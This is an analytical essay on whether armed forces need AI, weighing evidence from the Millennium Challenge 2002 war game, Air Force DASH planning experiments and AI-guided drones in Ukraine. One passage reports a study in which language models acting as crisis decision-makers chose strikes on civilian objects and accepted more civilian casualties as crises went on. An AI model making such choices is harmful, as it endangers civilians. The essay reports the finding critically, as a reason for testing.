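It was hardest to establish whether the forces had needed the expensive weapons. The F-117 was the only attack aircraft in the audit that Iraqi fire neither shot down nor damaged, but this doesn't prove that they needed stealth, because it flew only at night and at medium altitude, where all types suffered least. The non-stealthy F-16 and F-111F also suffered no losses at night, and each flew at least as many night strikes as the F-117. After losing two F-16s around Baghdad on the third day, the Air Force did stop sending large daylight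 formations of them against the city. That is some evidence that it needed something other than F-16s by day, which is a much narrower claim than that it needed stealth.

Supporters of the new weapons were furious. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* accused the auditors of planting the impression that stealth aircraft and precision weapons had done no better than older and cheaper systems. The criticism has some force, because failing to find a difference in bad data is poor evidence that none exists. Most targets had been attacked by several types of aircraft, often before anyone assessed the damage, so nobody could tell which bomb had caused which damage. But the auditors acknowledged these limits, and they accepted that the performance of some advanced systems may well have been unprecedented. The people making claims for the new weapons had the same data and were much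 less cautious.

Even perfect records of the 1991 Gulf War would show only how weapons performed under the conditions of that war. The coalition had nearly six months to prepare, and Iraq hardly tried to jam the coalition's weapons. Low cloud, which blocks targeting lasers, covers Baghdad about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent at Osan in South Korea.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

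The American war game Millennium Challenge 2002 is the standard example of an exercise whose organisers reversed an unwelcome result. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reconstructed it from interviews and official documents. Congress had ordered the exercise, which cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some in the field and others in computer simulations. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it to test ideas for fighting a war in 2007. One was "operational net assessment", which meant studying the enemy as a set of connected systems to find the links worth breaking. General William Kernan, who led the command, promised beforehand that the opposing side, called Red, would have free play and could win.

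Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red against the American side, Blue. He expected Blue to attack, so he struck first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives rammed the fleet. Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper remembered this taking five or ten minutes.

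Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise an invasion, so Kernan told the controllers to refloat the ships. The controllers later barred Red from shooting at Blue's transport aircraft and made it put its air defences in the open. From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions directly to Red's chief of staff, and Van Riper gave up command.

*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) describes how the controllers then intervened. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four defended islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Blue also wanted to kill the Red commander, but its surveillance could not find him in the simulation. The controllers scripted his location every day from 5 August until Blue's special forces killed him on 9 August. This is a clear case of hand-fed data, because Blue's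 methods were partly meant to find such people. Blue's commander also cited a planned raid on a terrorist group as a sign that net assessment worked, but the controllers had given his staff the information.

Kernan defended the event to reporters that September, in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said it was an experiment and that Van Riper had judged it as an exercise. The command had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. In a real war, Blue would have landed elsewhere or waited for chemical weapons to disperse. Here it could do neither, so the controllers did not let Red use chemical weapons.

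He also argued that the ships were sunk partly because of how the exercise was set up. The live ships had to stay in approved training lanes, and the simulation moved their computer counterparts to match, which put the simulated fleet just off the enemy's shore instead of over the horizon. Technicians had also switched off the ships' simulated defences because they kept attacking civilian traffic.

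This defence is stronger than most retellings allow. It gives a good reason to refloat the ships, and it makes the sinking weak evidence that a real fleet would have been lost. In a partial check described in Van Riper's report, an expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, because the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting those missiles down. Blue's losses fell by only one ship. Kernan also did not claim that everything had succeeded. He said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, and that net assessment was not one of them.

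A force may reset a game to train its people, but it cannot count the second round as a test that it might have failed. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* called the event the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date. Zenko found that the same report also said the controllers had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

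The command's report did not become public until 2010. *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low Tech Warfare* (National Security Archive, 2024) reports that a researcher asked for Van Riper's report in 2013 and that the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it. Anyone auditing a claim based on a recent exercise will probably have only the press release. They should at least ask whether the opponent was free to win, whether anyone changed a result, and where the winning side got its information.

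### The test office after the cuts

Since the 1980s, the United States has had a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose Pentagon office (the "test office") approves test plans and reports to Congress on whether weapons work. The services that want the weapons do not control its verdicts.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate "any non-statutory or redundant functions" and cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The group covering land warfare went from 19 posts to 5.

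The list of programmes the office oversees also shrank, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Not all of the reduction means less scrutiny. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) explains that the office merged some entries to reflect how it already worked, and removed others after checking them against criteria such as cost and mission importance. But the staff who remained told GAO that they had more programmes to watch, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Stopping a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

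The staff were particularly worried that the services could use the "middle tier of acquisition", a pathway for developing or fielding equipment quickly, to avoid some operational tests. GAO did not report that any service had done so, but it asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require the test office to oversee these programmes. The department's reasoning is weak on this point, because work outside the statute can still be the only independent check on a new weapon.

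In July 2026 GAO added that the department had started rapid programmes with immature technology, meaning technology that developers had not yet shown to work well enough in realistic conditions. Starting early can be reasonable if testers catch the failures before troops depend on the system, but that is harder with fewer testers. Any claim that a force must have such a system by a given date also assumes that the system will work. Starting with immature technology weakens that assumption, because nobody knew whether the system would work when the programme began.

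The test office's results suggest that testing is more than a formality. In the 2025 fiscal year it could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems, and found 4 effective, 4 partly effective and 3 ineffective. Over the previous nine years it had found 53 per cent effective. The apparent decline may be due to chance, since even if the true rate were still 53 per cent, a result of 4 or fewer out of 11 would occur about one year in five. It is more worrying that 10 of the office's 28 evaluations lacked the data for a full judgement, because an official could truthfully say that the office had not found those systems ineffective.

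These totals do not separate AI-enabled systems from the rest, and the office's portfolio ranges from submarines to an army payroll system, so the totals can't be used as a pass rate for military AI. On AI and autonomy, DOT&E mainly describes what testers still need. It wants large and sustained investment in test ranges and equipment, partly so that testers can imitate enemies who use AI. It also says that heavy use of AI makes it more important than ever to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and that surveys are often the only way to measure them. These measurements matter most for decision-support software, which can give good advice in the laboratory and still fail because tired officers ignore it or approve everything.

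The office also plans to save time by drawing on data from contractors' own tests and from early use by troops, which should help it find faults sooner. But a contractor's test is more like a vendor demonstration than an operational test, and an evaluation that relies on it has the same problem of hand-picked results. An auditor reading a favourable report from now on should check who collected the data.

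### When exercises have to include AI

Under Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. A decent argument for this is that troops need practice with new tools before a war, and commanders who dislike change may never try them unless pushed.

Exercises that include AI are poor evidence of need if headquarters lose money by leaving it out. Suppose that ten headquarters each plan an exercise, and four of them have a task for which they want AI. If they choose freely, only those four exercises include it, and its presence is a good sign that the commander saw a use for it. If the other six would lose money by leaving it out, they add it too, and an auditor can no longer tell which headquarters wanted it. An official could still report accurately that every major exercise that year relied on AI, even though most of the headquarters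 had no need for it.

The rule also discourages comparison groups. To find out whether a staff needs a planning tool, someone has to run the same problem without it, and doing so now puts funding at risk. Even honest organisers have a reason to describe the tool's contribution generously, because "meaningful" use protects the budget.

The department could avoid most of the damage by exempting comparison exercises from the policy and having someone other than the organiser write up the results. Until it does, an auditor should treat the use of AI in an exercise after January 2026 as a sign that the organisers complied with the policy, and look for a run without AI before accepting that the force needed AI.

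## The argument from speed

Some officials argue that armed forces need AI because combat has become too fast for people. The argument has two premises.

1. In combat, a force must make some decisions faster than people can make them.
2. The side that decides faster wins.

Conclusion: machines must make those decisions, or at least propose them to people.

The first premise describes a gap, and the second explains why the gap would be dangerous. Anyone making the argument still has to show that the machine decides well and that nothing else would save the same time. The conclusion also includes two quite different remedies, letting the machine decide and having it propose options to a person. Proposals help only when people have time to choose between options but not to work them out, so they are no help if a decision is due in two seconds.

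### Stopping a missile in the last seconds

The argument is strongest for a ship under missile attack, because anyone can calculate the time available by dividing distance by speed. A ship's radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, so it might detect a missile flying a few metres above the waves only when the missile is 25 kilometres away. At 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, the missile arrives 36 seconds later. If the ship's last-resort gun has a range of 2 kilometres and must destroy the missile at least 500 metres away to keep debris from hitting the ship, the missile crosses the 1,500 metres between those points in 2.1 seconds.

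No sailor can aim, fire and correct the aim in 2.1 seconds, so the gun has to do all three automatically. It is less clear whether the decision to engage must also be automatic. The missile takes about 33 seconds to come within the gun's range, and an alert crew could use some of that time to approve the shot. But if six missiles arrive together and the crew considers them one by one, it has between five and six seconds for each. Against a single slower missile, flying at 250 metres a second, the crew would have a minute and a half.

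Navies avoid the problem by having the crew decide beforehand, when they set the limits of a gun such as Phalanx and switch it to automatic. The claim that a ship needs such a gun is sound if the ship may face several fast missiles at once. Decoys might do the same job, but with 36 seconds' warning they would need to be nearly as automatic as the gun. But the claim does not extend to modern AI, because the US Navy has had Phalanx since about 1980.

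Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has used similar cases to argue for commercial AI. In a podcast that SecurityWeek covered in March 2026, he said the United States needed AI for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, and imagined having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Such a short deadline is a decent argument for automatic interception but not for a frontier model, because steering an interceptor is a narrow task that engineers have long handled with specialised software.

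Michael also said that a human operator might be unable to make out the target by eye. This problem is separate from speed, because an operator with plenty of time could still fail to tell a warhead from a decoy. AI may well help with it, but *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still looking for AI that could make sense of the confusion of missile defence in September 2026. The need may be real, but the Pentagon's search is not evidence that such AI works.

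A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Michael had asked Anthropic, an AI company, whether the military could use its model to help shoot down an intercontinental missile during a nuclear attack. The official and the company disagree about how its chief executive answered, but the company says it had agreed to let the military use its model for missile defence.

Automatic defences also make mistakes. In 2003 a US Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a missile and killed both crew members. A ship alone at sea can accept that risk more easily than a battery with friendly aircraft overhead, so even for these defences the case for automatic fire depends on what other aircraft are nearby.

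### Does the faster side win?

The second premise owes much to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who wanted to explain air combat in the Korean War. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, summarises Boyd's model, the OODA loop, as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. Boyd's influence on US doctrine led to the view that success often depends on completing the cycle faster and more accurately than the enemy. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* gives a simpler version of this view, in which the faster side can "effectively lap the slower decision-makers".

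The simpler version of the argument leaves out accuracy, and a commander who quickly sends aircraft to the wrong place has gained nothing. It also works only if deciding is a slow part of the cycle. That may be true for a pilot in a dogfight, since the aircraft starts to turn as soon as the pilot moves the stick, but a headquarters usually has to wait for other things. Faster planning shortens only part of the US Air Force's process for striking a target, for which Phister, an Air Force researcher, lists seven stages: anticipate, find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

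Suppose a headquarters wants to destroy a bridge. Its staff plan the strike in 16 minutes, ground crews take two hours to fuel and arm the aircraft, and the flight takes another hour. If software cuts the planning to eight seconds, the bombs land after three hours instead of three hours and 16 minutes, and the bridge will be there at either time. The software saves no time if the squadron has no suitable bombs until Thursday, or if the staff are waiting for a satellite picture or a general's approval.

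A mobile missile launcher that stops for 20 minutes before driving away is a much better example for supporters of AI. If an armed aircraft is circling ten minutes away, a strike that takes 16 minutes to plan arrives too late, while one planned in eight seconds arrives with nearly ten minutes to spare. A force that expects to hunt many such launchers has a real gap, although it could also narrow the gap by preparing plans in advance or letting the pilot decide.

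So the argument extends beyond missile defence, but only to tasks where planning makes the force late. Shannon Pallone, a Space Force official who manages command and communications programmes, described a sensible way to find such tasks. She told Air & Space Forces Magazine that her office was trying to remove delay from the whole system by asking "where do we get the biggest improvements first".

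### The first two DASH experiments

The best public evidence on machine planning comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments that began in 2025. The experiments follow an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that 13 of these are part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Each experiment in 2025 covered one of the 13.

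Battle managers first worked through a simulated scenario with their usual tools, which gave the Air Force a baseline. Software teams watched them, wrote AI tools, and tried them on similar scenarios while the battle managers gave advice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, one of the organisers, on how this differs from a test: "In a test, people go in expecting to pass." The baseline makes DASH much better evidence than a vendor's demonstration, but still weaker evidence than an operational test.

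In the DASH-1 sprint in April 2025, four companies and an Air Force team wrote tools for American and Canadian battle managers. The task was to work out what a force could and should do about something on the battlefield, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the Air Force's initial analysis. Average decision time fell seven-fold when people used the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Henley works in Air Force public affairs, so these are the service's own figures. The battle managers had also practised on the first scenario before using the tools in the second, which probably explains some of the improvement but could hardly account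 for a seven-fold drop in decision time.

DASH-2 followed in July 2025, with six companies and one Air Force team. Their tools had to choose the best available weapon for a target, and the organisers compared people working alone with people using the tools. Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the project, later told reporters that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the machines ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into a 400-fold gain, by comparing the time per plan:

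- People: 960 seconds ÷ 3 plans = 320 seconds per plan
- Machines: 8 seconds ÷ 10 plans = 0.8 seconds per plan
- 320 ÷ 0.8 = 400

The arithmetic is right, but a commander waiting for a set of options cares about how long the wait is, which fell from 960 seconds to 8, a 120-fold gain. The larger figure also reflects the seven additional plans the machines produced, which are useful only if the commander can use them.

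Even the 120-fold figure is uncertain. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team behind the experiments, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. A 16-fold gain would cut 16 minutes to one minute rather than eight seconds. Perhaps Ohlund was averaging across teams while Claude described a fast one. One of the battle managers also recalled that the process took about 10 minutes without the tools, not 16. People who quote a single number for DASH-2 should say which one and where it came from.

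Some of the machines' plans would not have worked. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, reports Claude's example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A tired officer could easily miss such a subtle mistake. The Air Force was partly to blame, because in some experiments it had not given the software any weather data. Claude also pointed out that the teams had only two weeks to write their tools, and he expected a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

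The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) states that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The Air Force has not said how many plans were unworkable overall. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. The software ranked the solutions, but there were far more than anyone could read.

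Checking the plans greatly reduces the gain in speed. Suppose that 70 per cent of plans are valid, whether people or machines wrote them, and that an officer needs one minute to check each. If the officer checks every plan, the people's three plans take 19 minutes and the machines' ten take just over 10, so the machines are not quite twice as fast. If the officer stops at the first valid plan, checking takes about a minute and a half on average, and the machines are about 11 times as fast. That is still a large improvement, but the size of the gain now depends mostly on how the officer checks the plans.

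### Were the machines better planners in DASH-3?

DASH-3, in September 2025, produced the most striking result. Six companies and an Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, routes and timing. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and the best reached 97 per cent.

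If this held up in war, it would matter much more than the gain in speed, since a plan that fails half the time is a poor plan however quickly it was made. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, which includes a long interview with Ohlund, gives several reasons for caution.

First, 97 per cent was the best tool's score, while 48 per cent described the people in general. Picking the best of several results exaggerates quality even when nobody cheats. Suppose seven tools each had a true rate of 80 per cent and graders marked 20 plans from each (the 80 and the 20 are invented). The highest score would average about 91 per cent by luck alone. But luck cannot explain the whole gap, because if all seven tools were no better than the people, the highest score would average only about 63 per cent. At least one tool therefore probably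 planned better than these people on these problems, but it is unclear how the other tools did.

The people were also working outside their training. Most of them knew air operations, but the organisers gave them an hour of problems involving ships, satellites, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, because the wider project is meant to serve operations that involve all the services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Breaking Defense pointed out that the problems were new to the software too. The people and the software had the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot its contents under pressure, a problem the best tools did not have.

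This defence is fair as far as it goes, but DASH-3 did not compare the tools with a team of suitable specialists. If a headquarters has to protect a Navy ship, the obvious alternative to software is a naval officer on the staff. A much smaller test hints that software may be faster than people who know the subject, but no more accurate. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), four air force analysts and an AI system answered ten questions on doctrine that the analysts knew well. The system got eight right in about seven minutes. Three of the analysts got all ten right but took between 23 and 42 minutes, and the fourth got eight right in 15 minutes. However, the test was a quiz rather than a planning exercise, and four people is a very small sample.

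DASH-3 used unclassified imitations of the data that battle managers normally use. This let companies take part without months of security checks, but it meant the battle managers worked without the systems and figures they knew. The company with the best tool had also reworked the whole briefing for its software, including every spreadsheet and all the written guidance. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed, and the "under one minute" figure does not include the time it takes.

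The weather is a bigger worry, because it was behind some of the earlier mistakes. The simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. A planner that is told an airfield has closed doesn't have to work out that clouds will blind a missile. The 97 per cent may therefore be weak evidence that the developers had fixed the fault from DASH-2.

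Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the experiments, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*, 2026) that the tools were "not perfect" but that participants "would love to have them tomorrow". That is good evidence that the tools are useful. To show that the Air Force needs them, someone would have to find a mission that fails because a properly staffed headquarters plans too slowly or too badly.

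### How much time a faster plan saves

Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in battle management. Let *p* be the share of the total time that planning takes, and *s* the number of times faster the machine does it. If nothing else changes, then:

new total time ÷ old total time = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In DASH-3, planning went from 19 minutes to about one, so *s* is 19. If all 13 steps took 19 minutes each, *p* would be 1/13, and the whole process would shrink by about 7 per cent, from 4 hours 7 minutes to 3 hours 49 minutes. Even instant planning would save less than 8 per cent.

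The steps surely do not take equal time. If planning took half the total time, the same machine would save 47 per cent. Anyone who claims that AI planning will speed up a headquarters therefore needs to know *p*, which the published DASH results do not include.

Supporters reasonably reply that machines can speed up the other 12 steps too. The Air Force hopes to have an AI service for each step. In the example with equal steps, speeding up three of them 19-fold would save 22 per cent of the time, and speeding up all 13 would cut the process to 13 minutes.

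In May 2026 the Air Force tried three steps together in an experiment called MASH. The software recommended what to do about a target, matched weapons to that action, and then built the courses of action. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now do five or six with the tool. That is a solid gain but far below 120-fold, as expected when people still do part of the work. It is also one officer's account, and his team had practised for a week. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was continuing and that "initial trends" resembled the earlier results.

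The Air Force ran another DASH in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that researchers measured runs with and without the companies' software in real time, but it gives no figures for speed or validity. The Air Force evidently has the data to show whether the 2025 gains lasted.

Automating every step also creates problems that automating a single step does not. If each of 13 machines were right 97 per cent of the time, their errors were independent and nobody corrected them, about a third of the finished plans would contain a mistake. People can catch some of these mistakes, but that takes time. Some steps also need someone else's authority. Ohlund noted that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare the options for a commander who does.

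As machines get faster, human steps take up a larger share of the total time. If 12 machine steps took a minute each and a commander's approval took ten, the approval would account for nearly half of the 22 minutes. Officials would then be tempted to say that they no longer had time for it.

### Escalation

Critics object that fast machines could make wars start or spread more easily. An officer with less time is less likely to discover that an alarm is false or that the enemy is about to back down. If both sides speed up, each also has to respond to the other's machines. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier research that language models may be biased toward harsher action.

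Drinkall tested part of this objection by having three AI models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, act as the decision-makers in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes attacked civilian objects. A score for the civilian casualties they would accept rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. LLaMA chose about 3.5 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, while Gemini chose 0.9.

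This is a reason to test any model before it advises a commander, but it is weak evidence about the tools in DASH. All three models are now old. Drinkall tested the publicly available versions and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The study also compared the models with each other rather than with officers, whose tolerance for casualties might also rise during a crisis. The DASH tools had a much narrower job, and people decided whether to follow their recommendations.

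Supporters also answer that quick planning gives people more time to think. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's model of 52 decisions, told DefenseScoop that he wanted machines to do most of the computing so that people could spend longer on moral questions and creative solutions. This could well happen, since a commander who gets a plan after one minute instead of 19 has 18 minutes to question it.

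But the commander could also use the 18 minutes to attack sooner, as the second premise implies they should. The same minutes can't be used for both judgement and an earlier attack, so officials who promise more time for judgement have to accept that the force will sometimes act later than it could. Such a delay would be foolish for a ship's gun firing at a missile. But when a strike might bring another country into a war, 18 minutes of checking is usually worth more than an earlier attack, and a force could protect that time by writing a minimum review period into its rules.

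## The argument from jamming and lost communications

A rule that gives a commander time to think does not help once the commander has lost contact with the weapon. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, pilots steer most attack drones by radio, and both sides jam the signal. The argument for autonomy is that an enemy who can cut the link can defeat any weapon that depends on a pilot, so the weapon must be able to finish its attack alone. In The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), Mykhailo Fedorov, who has since become Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine had to field AI-powered drones in large numbers quickly or risk defeat. He also said that the government wanted to stimulate "every stage of autonomy".

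But "finish its attack" could mean that the drone keeps flying at a truck the pilot has picked, or that it looks for a truck and decides to hit it. Jamming creates a need for the first ability much more often than for the second.

### How jamming stops a drone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Most FPV drones carry an explosive charge and crash into the target. The pilot's commands and the drone's video both travel by radio. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the frequencies they use, so the receivers can no longer pick out the real signal. The pilot then loses control of the drone or can't see where it is going.

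Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes two Russian jamming methods in the March 2025 report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, while larger ones with powerful generators cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block radio waves, so a drone may lose its link as it descends even when nobody is jamming it.

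Jammers can also block satellite navigation signals. This hardly affects a cheap FPV drone, which has no satellite receiver and whose pilot navigates by landmarks. A long-range drone needs to determine its position, and some Ukrainian models do so by comparing camera images with stored satellite images and terrain data. They can then follow a planned route without satellite navigation or a pilot.

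Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last stretch of its flight. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view, places a cursor over it and flips a switch. In a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then tracks the target in the video and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. The module cost between $50 and $100 in early 2025. Because all the computing happens on board, the attack can continue after the link to the pilot fails.

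A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cross a 300-metre ring of jamming. Early modules from another Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, could guide a drone over the last 400 metres, just enough for the pilot to hand over control outside the ring. By summer 2025 their range was 2,000 metres. A wider belt of jamming is harder to handle because the drone may lose its link before the pilot has found a target. One Ukrainian system uses a simple "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.

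The New York Times watched terminal guidance succeed near the village of Borysivka. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from hitting a warehouse. A pilot then flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and locked it onto the building. The pilot lost contact during the dive, but the drone still hit the warehouse wall.

### Holding a target and choosing one

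The pilot and navigator chose that warehouse themselves. A drone that can only hold a target is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not select what it attacks. Selecting a target requires automatic target recognition, which CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* treats separately from guidance in the last stretch of flight. Recognition software finds objects in the video and labels them, for example as tanks or trucks. The drone becomes an autonomous weapon only if it then attacks whatever matches a label without waiting for an operator to confirm.

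In practice the boundary is less clear. The simplest lock follows a patch of pixels, and shadows or trees can disrupt it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, whose lock moved from its target to a pile of debris. Developers add object recognition to prevent such errors. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters journalists Pavlov and Hunder in November 2025 that when he marks a car from two or three kilometres away, the system adjusts the mark to the car, because its makers trained it on pictures of vehicles. This helps, but it gives the software a small part in deciding what the drone hits. If two cars are close together, it might lock onto the wrong one, and a pilot who has lost the link cannot correct it.

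### What the hit rates show

The best field record of drones without onboard guidance comes from Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025 and kept his own statistics. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports that 43 per cent of the team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent, Ukrainian jammers accounted for another 3 per cent, and interference from other drones for at least 3 per cent. In about 10 per cent, the drone hit but the warhead failed. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference.

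These are one team's figures, but they allow a rough estimate of what terminal guidance could add. Suppose it had prevented every loss to enemy jamming, and those sorties had then gone as well as the others:

43 ÷ (100 − 31) = 62 per cent

Supporters most often quote a higher figure from CSIS, that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Bondar took this from interviews, in which several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were right. It is therefore an informed estimate, partly from people who sell the product, and not a count of sorties. CSIS also describes the gain as three to four times, but its ranges imply anything from 3.5 to eight times.

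Much of that gain comes from the low starting point. Operators told CSIS that most FPV missions succeeded only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 per cent. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a report by the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 per cent arrived. A success rate of 75 per cent would be five times that of a crew at 15 per cent, but less than double that of Jajcay's team.

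Jajcay's team would have reached only 80 per cent if the module had saved every sortie lost to jamming or interference, so reaching 75 would have required saving nearly all of them. Saving that many seems optimistic, because some drones meet the jamming before their target comes into view. But terminal guidance can also correct pilots' mistakes and compensate for the signal delay of two or three seconds. The CSIS figure could be right for good conditions but is probably too high as an average.

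Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, which makes one of these modules, made a similar claim in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. He said that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent with the company's products, but called the results preliminary. Bondar had also interviewed him for the CSIS report, so the two estimates may not be independent. She told the same newspaper that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

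Soldiers disagree about how well the technology works. Mex said that without it he could "absolutely" not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. A captain in the Khartia brigade, which carried out the Borysivka strike, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons controlled by skilled humans. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, a pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting found it unfinished and poor against moving targets.

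In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) argues that the technology has since largely solved the problem Jajcay described. The drones are better and more common than they were. Ukraine bought about 10,000 with AI guidance in 2024, or 0.5 per cent of its drone purchases, and Bondar estimated for Breaking Defense (2025) that it wanted the share to reach at least half in 2025. NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year. That is still only one for every 90 of the 4.5 million FPV drones Ukraine produced in 2025, although other companies supply modules too.

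The most impressive results of 2026 come from the Hornet, an American fixed-wing drone that Ukrainian crews send far behind the front to attack supply trucks. The operator confirms a target and the software guides the drone into it. *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) draws on several days spent with a crew whose unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. But the number of strikes also rises when a unit has more drones to launch, and the Hornet is cheap and plentiful. The unit's deputy commander for drones credited better tactics, experience and intelligence as well as the aircraft.

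None of these figures comes from a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with the guidance on and off. Such a trial would be easy to run, because the pilot decides whether to turn the guidance on.

Terminal guidance also does not protect drones from being shot down. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps estimated in June 2026 that jamming made up about 10 per cent of the effort against drones. The rest included nets, interceptor drones and hundreds of people with shotguns. RUSI estimates that only about one in ten long-range strike drones reaches its target, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

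The gap is real but overstated. At the end of 2025, drones under full human control still far outnumbered other drones and caused most battlefield wounds, which could not be true if jamming generally defeated them. Jamming defeats them at certain places and times, often around the most valuable targets. Part of the gap was also self-inflicted, because Jajcay's commanders sometimes insisted on a flight when enemy jammers were almost certainly running.

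### The fibre-optic drone

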